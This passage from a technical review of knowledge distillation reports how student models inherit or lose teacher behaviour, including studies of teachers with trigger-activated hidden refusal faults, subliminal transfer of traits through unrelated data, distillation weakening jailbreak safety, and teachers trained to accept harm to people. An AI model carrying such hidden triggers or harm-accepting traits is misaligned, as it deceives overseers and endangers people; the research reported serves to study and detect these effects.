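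An "error" in the Shakespeare test is also mild. It means the teacher's most likely next character wasn't the one Shakespeare used, though the teacher's choice may have been good English too.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that students inherit specific faults. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced every "the" in a teacher's training text with "tha", and then distilled the teacher into students that also learned from the ordinary text. They counted how the models completed "th" in the test:

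| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty teacher | 454 | 285 |
| No teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The model without a teacher presumably wrote "tha" at the start of words such as "that". When the teacher's output had a weight of 0.1, training on the correct text as well kept the student from copying any of the fault, but at 0.9 the student copied nearly all of it. If the clinic's developer has reliable labels, giving them more weight should limit how many of the teacher's errors the student copies.

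### Small students and difficult teachers

Stanton and colleagues could dismiss capacity as the main cause because most of their students were as large as the teacher or one of its components. But language-model students are often much smaller than their teachers. Researchers call it a "capacity gap" when a student learns badly from a far more capable teacher.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) examined this in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* for students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning. Earlier studies had compared students only after distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added the same students before distillation to one of these comparisons, they found that distillation had usually made the students worse at mathematics, so the earlier work had mostly compared how much distillation harmed each student.

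They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and eight of these showed signs of a capacity gap. On those eight, the weaker teacher had an advantage with the smallest students, but this advantage shrank or reversed with larger students. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, only two of ten tasks showed signs of a gap. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. These are mostly single training runs with small test sets, so the result for any one task is uncertain, but a capacity gap clearly isn't a general rule.

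*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a more direct test. An evaluator takes part of a correct solution by the teacher, gives it to the student, and measures how often the student can finish it. If the student rarely succeeds, that solution may be poor training material for it, even though every step is right.

A small student can also learn some of its teacher's qualities much better than others. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with fewer than a billion parameters learned to summarise text. Distillation closed 92% of the gap to the teacher in summary length, but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. Limited capacity may not be the only reason, since length is also easy to learn from examples.

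### Behaviour that rarely appears in the training text

A student that learns from written answers can copy only what those answers contain. If a teacher warns about a dangerous drug combination in one answer out of 5,000, then 10,000 sampled answers will contain two such warnings on average, and there is a 14% chance that they will contain none.

Filtering can make rare cases rarer in the training data. Developers often keep only the answers that pass a check, and *PROOF-Gen* (2026) points out that this systematically removes the hardest scenarios. Suppose 5% of prompts are hard, and the teacher succeeds on 20% of these and 90% of the rest. After filtering, hard prompts make up only 1.2% of the training data, so the student gets the least practice where the teacher is weakest.

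Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the advantage of stronger teachers came mainly from supplying more correct solutions, not from better reasoning in each one. When the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, the students did worse.

A teacher's full probabilities can reveal behaviour that its sampled text doesn't. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers with a hidden fault that changed which requests they refused, but only if the prompt contained a trigger. If the sampled answers never showed this behaviour, the student had little evidence to learn it from, whereas the full probabilities could preserve more of it. Other traits can spread through text that looks unrelated to them. Teachers trained on benchmark questions passed on some of the resulting behaviour through sequences of numbers. A developer therefore can't predict everything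 a student will learn by reading its training data.

### Errors that build up as the student writes

Even a student that nearly matches its teacher at every position can drift away from it once it continues from its own text, a problem that researchers call exposure bias. Suppose a student departs from its teacher's text with a probability of 0.1% at each token, and in the worst case everything after a departure is wrong:

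| Length of answer | Chance of any departure | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 18% | 19 |
| 400 tokens | 33% | 71 |

When the length doubles, the chance of a departure nearly doubles, but the number of wrong tokens almost quadruples. If the average total variation between the two models at each step is at most $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's text, the total variation between their complete texts of $L$ tokens is at most $L\varepsilon$. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic when it states that this total variation can also grow with the square of the length. The quadratic growth applies to the number of wrong tokens. Real students will usually do better than this worst case, since many departures are harmless changes of wording and a model can sometimes correct itself.

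On-policy distillation reduces this problem, but the student can still miss answers that the teacher often gives. If the teacher would tell 30% of patients with a certain symptom to call an ambulance and the student would tell only 0.1%, a thousand of the student's own answers contain about one example of that advice. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL puts little direct penalty on a student for never trying outputs that the teacher is likely to produce.

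*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured how much more probability the teacher gave than the student to particular tokens at positions where the two disagreed strongly. Standard on-policy distillation reduced many of these gaps but made severe ones more common. The average divergence could fall while the student became less likely to give some of its teacher's answers.

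### How far the small experiments apply

The Shakespeare model has about 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 65 characters, while Mistral's largest Ministral 3 student has 14 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens. Wang's logical argument holds at any size, but the experimental results may not hold for models much larger than the Shakespeare model.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies larger models, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and teachers of up to 14 billion. On six mathematics tests, the correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher ranged from −0.09 to −0.63. As with the image classifiers, better students did not agree more with their teachers. Performance also had little relation to how closely the student's written reasoning resembled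 the teacher's. However, the researchers measured resemblance mainly by overlap in wording, so a student that followed the same steps in different words would appear unfaithful.

The finding that students improve without a real teacher is probably the least likely to apply to large language models. A uniform target over 131,000 tokens contains no information about language, and Mistral got better results from the teacher term alone than from mixing it with the ordinary loss. Ramesh and colleagues found that heavy random noise in a teacher's logits reduced one student's score from 55.9% to 5.9%. This shows that a misleading teacher does harm, but it doesn't establish that a good one helps. They also found that distillation improved a 0.5-billion-parameter student's mathematics scores by 10.4% over training on labels, but a 7-billion-parameter student's by only 0.2%. The comparison had no uniform-target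 control, so some of the small student's gain could still come from softer targets.

Students are more likely to inherit errors at a large scale too. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students copied their teacher most where its probabilities differed most from the labels. A language model's probabilities usually differ from the labels because it is rarely certain of the next token, even in its training text.

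Whether optimisation fails in large models may depend on the student's starting weights. Mistral pruned its students from a larger model, so they began with some of that model's weights. This may help them as the mixed weights helped Stanton and colleagues' students. A student that starts from a separately trained model lacks this advantage. The mixing experiment used a 20-layer image classifier, so its threshold of 37.5% is of little use for predicting how much of a language model a developer can prune before the student starts too far from the teacher.

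Developers of large students can reduce this uncertainty with controls of their own:

| Control | What a comparison with the distilled student reveals |
|---|---|
| The student before distillation | Whether distillation helped or did damage |
| The same student trained on labels or human answers | Whether adding a teacher helped |
| The same student with a uniform target | Whether the teacher's knowledge helped, or only softer targets |
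| A student of an unrelated teacher | Whether the student learned this teacher's particular habits |

Testing the undistilled student needs no extra training, so developers have little reason to omit it. Each of the other controls requires another training run, which may cost too much for a model with billions of parameters. A developer could run them on a smaller student first, although the results might change with size.

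## Behaviours that distilled models have been found to lose

A student can fail to learn a behaviour that its teacher has, or forget one that it had itself before distillation. Researchers have found both, mostly in small models that classify code, images or text. The evidence on large language models is more limited, and some behaviours have survived distillation or improved.

### Robustness to harmless changes

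A message that says "my son can't breathe" is as urgent as one that says "my daughter can't breathe". The clinic can therefore swap the two words and check that a model's answer stays the same, without asking a nurse what the right answer is. Software testers call this a metamorphic test. The rule they check, a metamorphic relation, states how a program's outputs on related inputs should compare. For a change that should make no difference, the relation is

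$$M(x') = M(x)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the changed one.

In *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, Panichella (2025) tested this relation on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models of code that each take up about 500 megabytes. The two tasks were deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing and deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw. AVATAR, an earlier distillation method, had produced 3-megabyte students. Panichella had ChatGPT replace the names of functions and their inputs with synonyms, which doesn't affect what the code does. The table shows how often each model then changed its answer.

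| Teacher and task | Teacher | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, duplicate code | 0.8% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT, duplicate code | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| CodeBERT, security flaws | 14.9% | 16.4% | 11.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT, security flaws | 14.6% | 16.0% | 10.4% |

The AVATAR student of CodeBERT changed its answer more than five times as often as its teacher when detecting duplicate code. The AVATAR students were only about a tenth worse than their teachers when detecting security flaws, but those teachers were already unreliable.

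The last column shows that students this small can be robust. MORPH, Panichella's own method, searches for student designs that withstand renaming and also trains the students on renamed code. Its students were nearly as robust as their teachers on duplicate code and more robust on security flaws. Much of that advantage probably comes from training on renamed code, because teachers that were also trained on it changed only 9.0% and 7.8% of their answers on security flaws.

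An attacker would choose new names more carefully. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, tested students from both methods against three programs that search for names that will mislead a model. They counted how many of a model's correct answers each program could change. Here are four of their 24 comparisons:

| Student and task | Attack | Accuracy, teacher and student | Answers changed, teacher and student |
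|---|---|---|---|
| AVATAR, CodeBERT, duplicate code | ALERT | 96.7%, 93.1% | 16.9%, 48.6% |
| MORPH, GraphCodeBERT, duplicate code | ALERT | 96.5%, 96.3% | 15.6%, 35.1% |
| MORPH, GraphCodeBERT, duplicate code | WIR-Random | 96.5%, 96.3% | 55.8%, 43.6% |
| AVATAR, CodeBERT, security flaws | WIR-Random | 61.7%, 60.6% | 42.2%, 89.6% |

The students were easier to mislead in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Awal and colleagues report a performance drop "up to 285% greater" than the teacher's. The largest ratio in their results is in the first row, where the student's figure is 2.9 times the teacher's. That is 188% greater, so the 285% seems to be the ratio itself. That student was also 3.6 points less accurate than its teacher, and made twice as many errors even without an attack. The last row is a better example of a loss that accuracy hides, because the student was only 1.1 points less accurate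 but the attack changed more than twice as many of its answers as of the teacher's.

Awal and colleagues also propose a testing framework, MetaCompress, which gives the teacher and student the same unaltered code and checks four relations between their outputs. Three of these produce a failure rate:

| What the student should match | Highest failure rate, duplicate code | Highest failure rate, security flaws |
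|---|---|---|
| The teacher's top answer | 7% | 36% |
| The teacher's probabilities, to within a KL divergence of 0.5 | 19% | 31% |
| The teacher's answer where the teacher is at least 90% confident, with at least 90% confidence | 4% | 62% |

These relations are closely related to agreement and KL divergence, so they measure the student's fidelity, not its robustness to changes. The 36% disagreement is lower than the 48% expected if the two models' errors were unrelated.

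The paper's widely quoted figure for "behavioral discrepancies" comes from this 62%. A student fails this check if it gives a different answer from its teacher or the same answer with less confidence, so the figure doesn't mean that the student's answer differed in 62% of cases. In one example, a teacher and its student both correctly judged that some code had a flaw, but the teacher gave this a 99% probability and the student gave it 51%. The teacher behind the 62% figure was right on only 61% of the security test, so some of its confidence was probably misplaced, and a less confident student could be an improvement.

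### Accuracy on particular classes and groups

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, looked for classes of image on which distillation had an unusually large effect. They trained each kind of model five times and tested whether the accuracy on each class had changed relative to the overall accuracy. This separates an uneven effect from a uniform drop. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they compared the distilled students with both their teachers and undistilled students:

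| Teacher and student | Temperature | Accuracy, teacher and student | Classes that differ from the teacher | Classes that differ from an undistilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 2 | 76.1%, 68.9% | 314 | 77 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 10 | 76.1%, 70.8% | 86 | 408 |
| ViT-Base, TinyViT | 2 | 81.0%, 78.8% | 397 | 83 |
| ViT-Base, TinyViT | 10 | 81.0%, 80.0% | 78 | 426 |

A higher temperature made the students' strengths and weaknesses more like their teachers'. The researchers' headline figure, that distillation affects up to 41% of classes, matches the 408 classes in the second row. It therefore measures how distillation changed the student rather than what the student failed to learn from the teacher.

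At the 5% significance level, about 50 classes would differ by chance, so the counts of 86 and 78 are weak evidence of a remaining difference. The counts of 314 and 397 are much stronger evidence. None of the counts shows how many classes got better and how many got worse.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also tested whether models treat groups of people differently. They used the equalized odds difference, which for two groups $a$ and $b$ is

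$$\text{EOD} = \max\big(|\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b|,\ |\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b|\big)$$

TPR is the share of positive cases that the model catches, and FPR is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. An EOD of zero means that both rates are the same for both groups. One model judged whether people in photographs were smiling, and another judged whether social media posts were toxic:

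| Task and groups | Teacher | Undistilled student | Distilled, temperature 1 | Distilled, temperature 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, by age | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Toxic posts, by race | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

By this measure, every distilled student was fairer than the undistilled one. Raising the temperature helped, but the benefit did not continue at 20 and above. At a temperature of 9, the student that judged posts had a smaller gender gap than its teacher but a race gap more than twice as large. A developer who checked only gender would have concluded that the student was fairer than its teacher. The photograph student was as accurate as its teacher (93.2% against 93.1%), but its gap between age groups was slightly larger.

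The clinic could run the same test by comparing how many urgent messages each model misses, and how many routine ones it flags, in English and in Spanish. The result may differ for other kinds of compression. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou cite earlier work in which pruning and quantization consistently made models treat underrepresented groups worse.

### Confidence and knowing when to abstain

A clinic might let a model sort messages by itself when it is at least 90% confident and send the rest to a nurse. If a student is as accurate as its teacher but more confident, more of its mistakes will go unreviewed.

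Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, studied this in an older language model, BERT, which has 109 million parameters. Its students, called TinyBERT, had six layers and 67 million parameters, or four layers and 14.5 million. For each input on which the teacher and student gave the same answer, the researchers took the difference in confidence, and then calculated

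$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(\text{confidence}_{\text{student}}(x) - \text{confidence}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big)^2}$$

The teacher's confidence counted as preserved if $\sigma$ was at most 0.05 on the training data. The six-layer students met this standard on three of six language tasks and the four-layer students on none. Overall calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, would have hidden some of the failures. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same, the teacher and six-layer student had similar calibration errors, 2.4 and 2.0, but $\sigma$ was 0.066.

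The results are worse on new data, which matter more to a user. These are three tasks on which the six-layer student was about as accurate as its teacher:

| Task | Accuracy on new data, teacher and student | $\sigma$, training data | $\sigma$, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 90.7%, 90.9% | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| QNLI (language inference) | 91.4%, 91.1% | 0.049 | 0.079 |
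| RTE (language inference) | 65.3%, 66.8% | 0.062 | 0.100 |

On new data, only one of the six tasks met the standard. Vengertsev and Sherman adjusted the training settings for the three tasks that had failed and brought $\sigma$ down to 0.05 or less on the training data, with no significant loss of accuracy. On new data, $\sigma$ was still between 0.06 and 0.093.

A student's confidence can also differ from its teacher's and be better calibrated. On QNLI, the four-layer student had a $\sigma$ of 0.094 on new data and was less accurate than the teacher, but its calibration error was 1.8, compared with 4.8 for the teacher. Developers should therefore measure the calibration error of both models as well as the difference in their confidence.

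MetaCompress's fourth relation is meant to check calibration. It groups inputs by the teacher's confidence and compares the teacher's and student's accuracy in each group. The average gap reached 14 points for one student on security flaws. But the calculation doesn't use the student's confidence, so it can't show whether the student is well calibrated.

There is little direct evidence about whether large language models lose the habit of abstaining when they are distilled. Wang lists abstention among the possible losses, but mainly cites work on confidence and abstention in general. A developer can test for this loss with unanswerable questions, like the clinic's vague messages in the previous section. The test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a student that always abstains would get a perfect score.

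### Refusing harmful requests

A developer can weaken a safeguard while trying to strengthen it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, wanted small language models to refuse harmful requests in more languages. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and trained three students on them. They then tested all the models on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages that were not in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these, and the students gave the following shares:

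| Student | Before distillation | After training on all the answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, an average of 19.7% of Gemma's answers and 8.6% of Qwen3's were unsafe. Llama's small rise could be due to chance. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample of 300 it classed 150 as unsafe, while people classed 136 as unsafe. That difference is too small to explain why Gemma's rate roughly quadrupled.

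The student models lost some of the safety they had before distillation. Their scores on school mathematics problems also fell, by 5 to 8 points, so the loss was not hidden by a steady score. The training data was the misleading sign, because it came from a teacher that was safer than any of the students.

About a third of the teacher's answers were what the researchers call "boundary" examples, such as careful discussions of controversial history. Leaving these out and training on simple refusals made two students safer than they had been before distillation, but Gemma still became less safe, and all three students' mathematics scores remained lower. The filtered dataset was also much smaller, which may account for some of the improvement.

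The effect also varied by language. In Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the training data, Qwen3 gave fewer nonsensical answers after training but more unsafe ones, while Llama gave slightly fewer unsafe answers. A developer who tested only in English would have missed both changes.

A developer may distil a teacher model's reasoning without its safety training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek then trained other companies' smaller models on about 800,000 samples from R1, but documented no safety training for these models.

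*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that a distilled model from outside the project, with 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. The project's own student, OpenThinker-7B, gave harmful answers to 36.8%. The project also found that training Qwen2.5 models on reasoning had made them less safe. This finding compares the students with their starting models, so it doesn't establish how much less safe they are than their teachers.

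Other results are more encouraging. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that training on R1's reasoning made two models better at resisting one kind of attack and made little difference to three others. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) gave the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student further safety training with analyses from three different teachers:

| Teacher | Harmful answers on HarmBench | School mathematics |
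|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 84.4% |
| The student itself | 77% | 80.5% |

The first two versions differ by 1 point in mathematics but by 37 points in harmful answers. A developer who compared only their mathematics scores would not learn how much safer one of them is.

Safety figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* reports that the version that taught itself was slightly safer than the original student, which suggests the original gave harmful answers to more than about 77% of requests. *OpenThoughts* measured 30.5% for the same student on a test with the same name, so the two test setups must have differed. Evaluators should compare a student, its starting model and its teacher under identical conditions.

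Evaluators should read whole answers to judge whether a distilled model has refused a request. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which studies on-policy distillation, includes an example of a student that, partway through training, apologised as if refusing and then gave some of the information. A program that counted apologies would have scored this as a refusal. Later in training, the student refused properly. Evaluators also need to test harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) therefore gives distilled reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts separate scores for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones.

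### Distillation without permission

A common argument against distilling a company's model without its permission is that the copy will lack the original's safeguards. The measurements above support part of this argument. A student doesn't automatically learn to refuse what its teacher refuses, and distillation can weaken safeguards the student already had.

Whether a company has permission to distil a model has no effect on what the student model learns. DeepSeek distilled its own model and still documented no safety training for the students. A company that distilled a rival's model without permission could add safety training or start from a model that already had some. It may have less reason to do so, but a safety test of one student can't establish the company's motives.

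Testing the argument directly would require comparing authorised and unauthorised students of the same teacher, along with the models they started from, on the same requests. None of the studies above did this, so claims by developers or governments that unauthorised copies lack safeguards have not been directly tested.

### How an agent works

Two agents can solve the same task in different ways. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the recorded actions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified problems with those of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student model trained on Claude's records.

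The student mostly kept its teacher's pattern of actions. It used every kind of action the teacher used, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action frequencies was 0.25, compared with 0.52 between generations of models from the same family. The two also shared their most distinctive habit, running a test immediately after creating a file.

But the student's actions were less varied. Their entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its choices over the possible actions, was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing from about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because Oderinwale analysed 284 records from the teacher and 498 from the student.

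Oderinwale suggests that closer imitation could make students more successful, since the student's successful attempts had more in common with the teacher's (20.4% overlap) than its failed ones did (19.3%). That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. The study also compares habits, so it doesn't establish that a narrower range of actions harmed the student. To test this, a developer could make a tool fail on purpose and count how often each agent finds another way to finish the task.

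A study of compression methods other than distillation gives a clearer example of a fault that standard scores miss. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) examined low-rank truncation, which replaces a model's weights with a simpler approximation. They gave models two written procedures, asked for the exact steps of one, and counted the steps in each answer that didn't belong to that procedure.

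A truncated copy of Mistral-7B had a perplexity only 1.07 times the original's, within the limit of 1.15 that Kennedy and Kennedy describe as standard, but it listed 1.7 more wrong steps per question than the original. A pruned copy had a higher perplexity, 1.18 times the original's, but listed no more wrong steps than the original, so perplexity didn't predict which copy would have the fault.

Of the three models Kennedy and Kennedy tested, only Mistral is a clear case. The truncated Qwen3-8B that listed extra steps had a perplexity 1.17 times the original's, slightly over the limit. The Llama copy within the limit showed no clear increase in extra steps. The models only listed steps and didn't carry them out. Kennedy and Kennedy also propose a quick check based on the difference between the original and compressed weights, but it won't work for a student whose architecture differs from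 its teacher's. A developer of such a student can still use the test itself, which needs only written procedures.

### Privacy, facts and variety

Distillation can preserve information that a developer would rather lose, such as private data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's message, was in a model's training data. A student that has seen only its teacher's outputs can still be vulnerable. Wang cites a 2023 paper by Jagielski and colleagues, *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, which found that distillation alone gives limited protection. Wang also cites later work in which language-model students inherited memorised examples from their teachers, to a degree that depended on the training objective. The clinic could check whether its student is noticeably more confident on messages from the teacher's training data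 than on similar messages that neither model has seen.

The evidence on factual accuracy is scattered. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student lost much more on factual recall than its average score suggests, and the small summarising student from the previous section improved little at staying faithful to the source. Wang points to research on models that cite documents, in which answer quality diverged from the quality of the supporting evidence. A developer can test this by checking whether each cited document supports the answer, then removing the document to see whether the student reports that it lacks the information.

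Evidence about variety is even more indirect. Wang relies mainly on experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained new models on the outputs of earlier ones until rare kinds of output disappeared. A single round of distillation is much milder. SWE-agent-LM-32B's narrower range of actions is consistent with some loss of variety, but this evidence comes from only one student. A simple test is to sample many answers to the same open question from the teacher and the student, then count the different ideas in each set.

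### Wang's taxonomy of losses

Wang sorts the possible losses into nine types. The last column of this table shows how strong the evidence is that each type occurs in distilled students. "Strong" means that controlled comparisons with repeated training runs have found the loss.

| Type of loss | What may change while the main score holds | Evidence in distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The probabilities of alternative answers | Strong |
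| Representation and relations | How the model processes an input internally | Limited, and the effect on users is unclear |
| Capability boundary | Behaviour on altered inputs, unusual cases and particular groups | Strong for small classifiers, though some students improved |
| Privacy and memorisation | What outsiders can learn about the training data | Moderate, with results that depend on the training objective |
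| Calibration and abstention | Confidence, and declining to answer | Moderate for confidence, weak for abstention |
| Process and on-policy stability | How the model works, and whether it recovers from its own errors | Weak for agents |
| Grounding and provenance | Which evidence the model uses and cites | Weak |
| Safety boundary | Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | Strong that some small language models forget earlier safety, mixed on what students learn from teachers |
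| Long tail and diversity | Rare or varied outputs | Weak for a single round of distillation |

Wang offers the taxonomy as a checklist and doesn't claim that every student model has every loss. The taxonomy is based partly on 50 papers chosen as representative examples, so it can't show how common each loss is. Researchers who look for a loss and don't find one may also be less likely to publish. A "strong" rating therefore means that the loss is real in the models tested, but it doesn't mean that the next student will probably have it.

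The ratings also shouldn't determine what a developer tests. Evidence about abstention is weak because few people have measured it in distilled language models, but a clinic's student model could still harm a patient by guessing what a vague message means. The clinic could reasonably test abstention first and, if its model never cites anything, skip testing citations.

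## When a student should copy its teacher and when it should not

Most of these tests treat a difference from the teacher as a possible loss. Whether it is a loss depends on what the student is for.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

Suppose a regulator wants to know how the clinic's teacher decides which messages are urgent. The regulator trains a surrogate model, a simple model such as a short list of rules, to predict the teacher's answers. If the teacher misses urgent messages in Spanish, the rules should miss them too, or the regulator won't discover the fault. The clinic's student, however, will replace the teacher, so the clinic would want the student to catch those messages.

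Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, defines the two aims as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell(\text{student}(x), \text{teacher}(x)), \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell(\text{student}(x), \text{truth}(x))$$

For a classifier, $\ell$ can be 0 when two answers match and 1 when they differ. Where the teacher is wrong, a student can match the teacher or the truth, but not both. Bewley takes this "fidelity-accuracy dilemma" from a 2004 critique by Zhou, who argued that developers should choose one aim and ignore the other. A surrogate that is more accurate than the model it explains is a bad result, because it can hide that model's limitations.

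The clinic's figures show how much the two aims conflict. Its teacher gets 500 of 10,000 messages wrong. The first row is the student from the earlier comparison, with 300 drops and 300 gains, and the others are hypothetical:

| Student | Drops | Gains | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current student | 300 | 300 | 94% | 95% |
| Without its drops | 0 | 300 | 97% | 98% |
| Perfect copy | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
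| Always right | 0 | 500 | 95% | 100% |

Removing the drops raises both fidelity and accuracy. The two conflict only once the student's remaining differences from the teacher are all corrections, because each further correction then raises accuracy and lowers fidelity by the same amount. A developer who chose whichever of the last two students agreed more with the teacher would pick the one that makes 500 mistakes.

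For agents the two aims can diverge further, because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next. Bewley describes an earlier experiment with decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees predicted the programs' actions on new data with over 99.9% accuracy, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Researchers still mix the two aims. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) train simple surrogates on the actions of agents that play video games, in order to explain those agents. They judge the surrogates partly by their game performance, but a surrogate can play well without explaining the agent accurately.

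Most distilled students are replacements, but fidelity still matters for them when nobody has recorded the right answer. The clinic has labels for urgency but probably none for the tone of a reply, and the teacher may be the best guide to tone. A sensible policy is to copy the teacher where it is the best evidence of what people want, and to correct it where labels or experts are better. Correction takes deliberate effort because students can copy a teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

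### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that don't visibly appear in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed their method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, and used 10,000 of them to train a student, which was the same model without the instruction. In one test, the student mentioned a wolf in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9%.

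*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction that also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher generated the data prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to a model without any instruction produced data that passed on the trait.

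Several results suggest that a shared starting model helps a student pick up its teacher's traits from unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. A student that started from the same model as the teacher became better at counting letters, though it remained far worse than the teacher. A student that started from a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

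Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Leaving out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training also reduced the 50.4% figure to 12.9%. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect requires neither LoRA nor shared starting weights, and that the teacher and student can differ in size and architecture.

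These findings conflict less than they seem to. A single example of transfer without LoRA shows that LoRA isn't necessary, but not that such transfer is common. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent between copies of one model, but notes that it can cross between models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. Most real distillation data are much broader than lists of numbers.

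### Traits carried by ordinary answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a setup closer to normal practice, in which students learned from correct answers to science questions. They made two teachers by training Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. One became more willing to accept harm to people to reach a goal, and the other less willing. They measured this with ManagerBench, which has a model choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided the risk in 24.9% of scenarios, the original model in 50.6% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. A control version, trained on scenarios in the same format but without a choice about safety, stayed close to the original at 48.6%. The teachers' scores on general knowledge and their willingness to answer harmful requests did not change significantly.

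The teachers then answered 16,364 questions. Tang and Yen kept only those that every version, including the control, had answered correctly at least once. They trained each student on one teacher's correct answers, so the students of different teachers saw the same questions and no harmful requests. None of the students started from the same model as its teacher. The table shows how often two of them avoided harm, followed by their accuracy on science questions they had not seen:

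| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 31.0% / 57.9% | 45.6% / 54.8% | 58.7% / 56.0% |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion | 28.1% / 64.1% | 44.7% / 62.3% | 51.5% / 64.2% |

For Qwen2.5, the choice of teacher changed harm avoidance by 27.7 points and accuracy by about 3. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

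The students did not become consistently more willing to answer harmful requests. On HarmBench, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 7% of such requests, compared with 9% for the student of the original teacher. Testing refusals alone would have missed the change. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also passed up useful actions more often when only property was at risk, so they were not simply safer.

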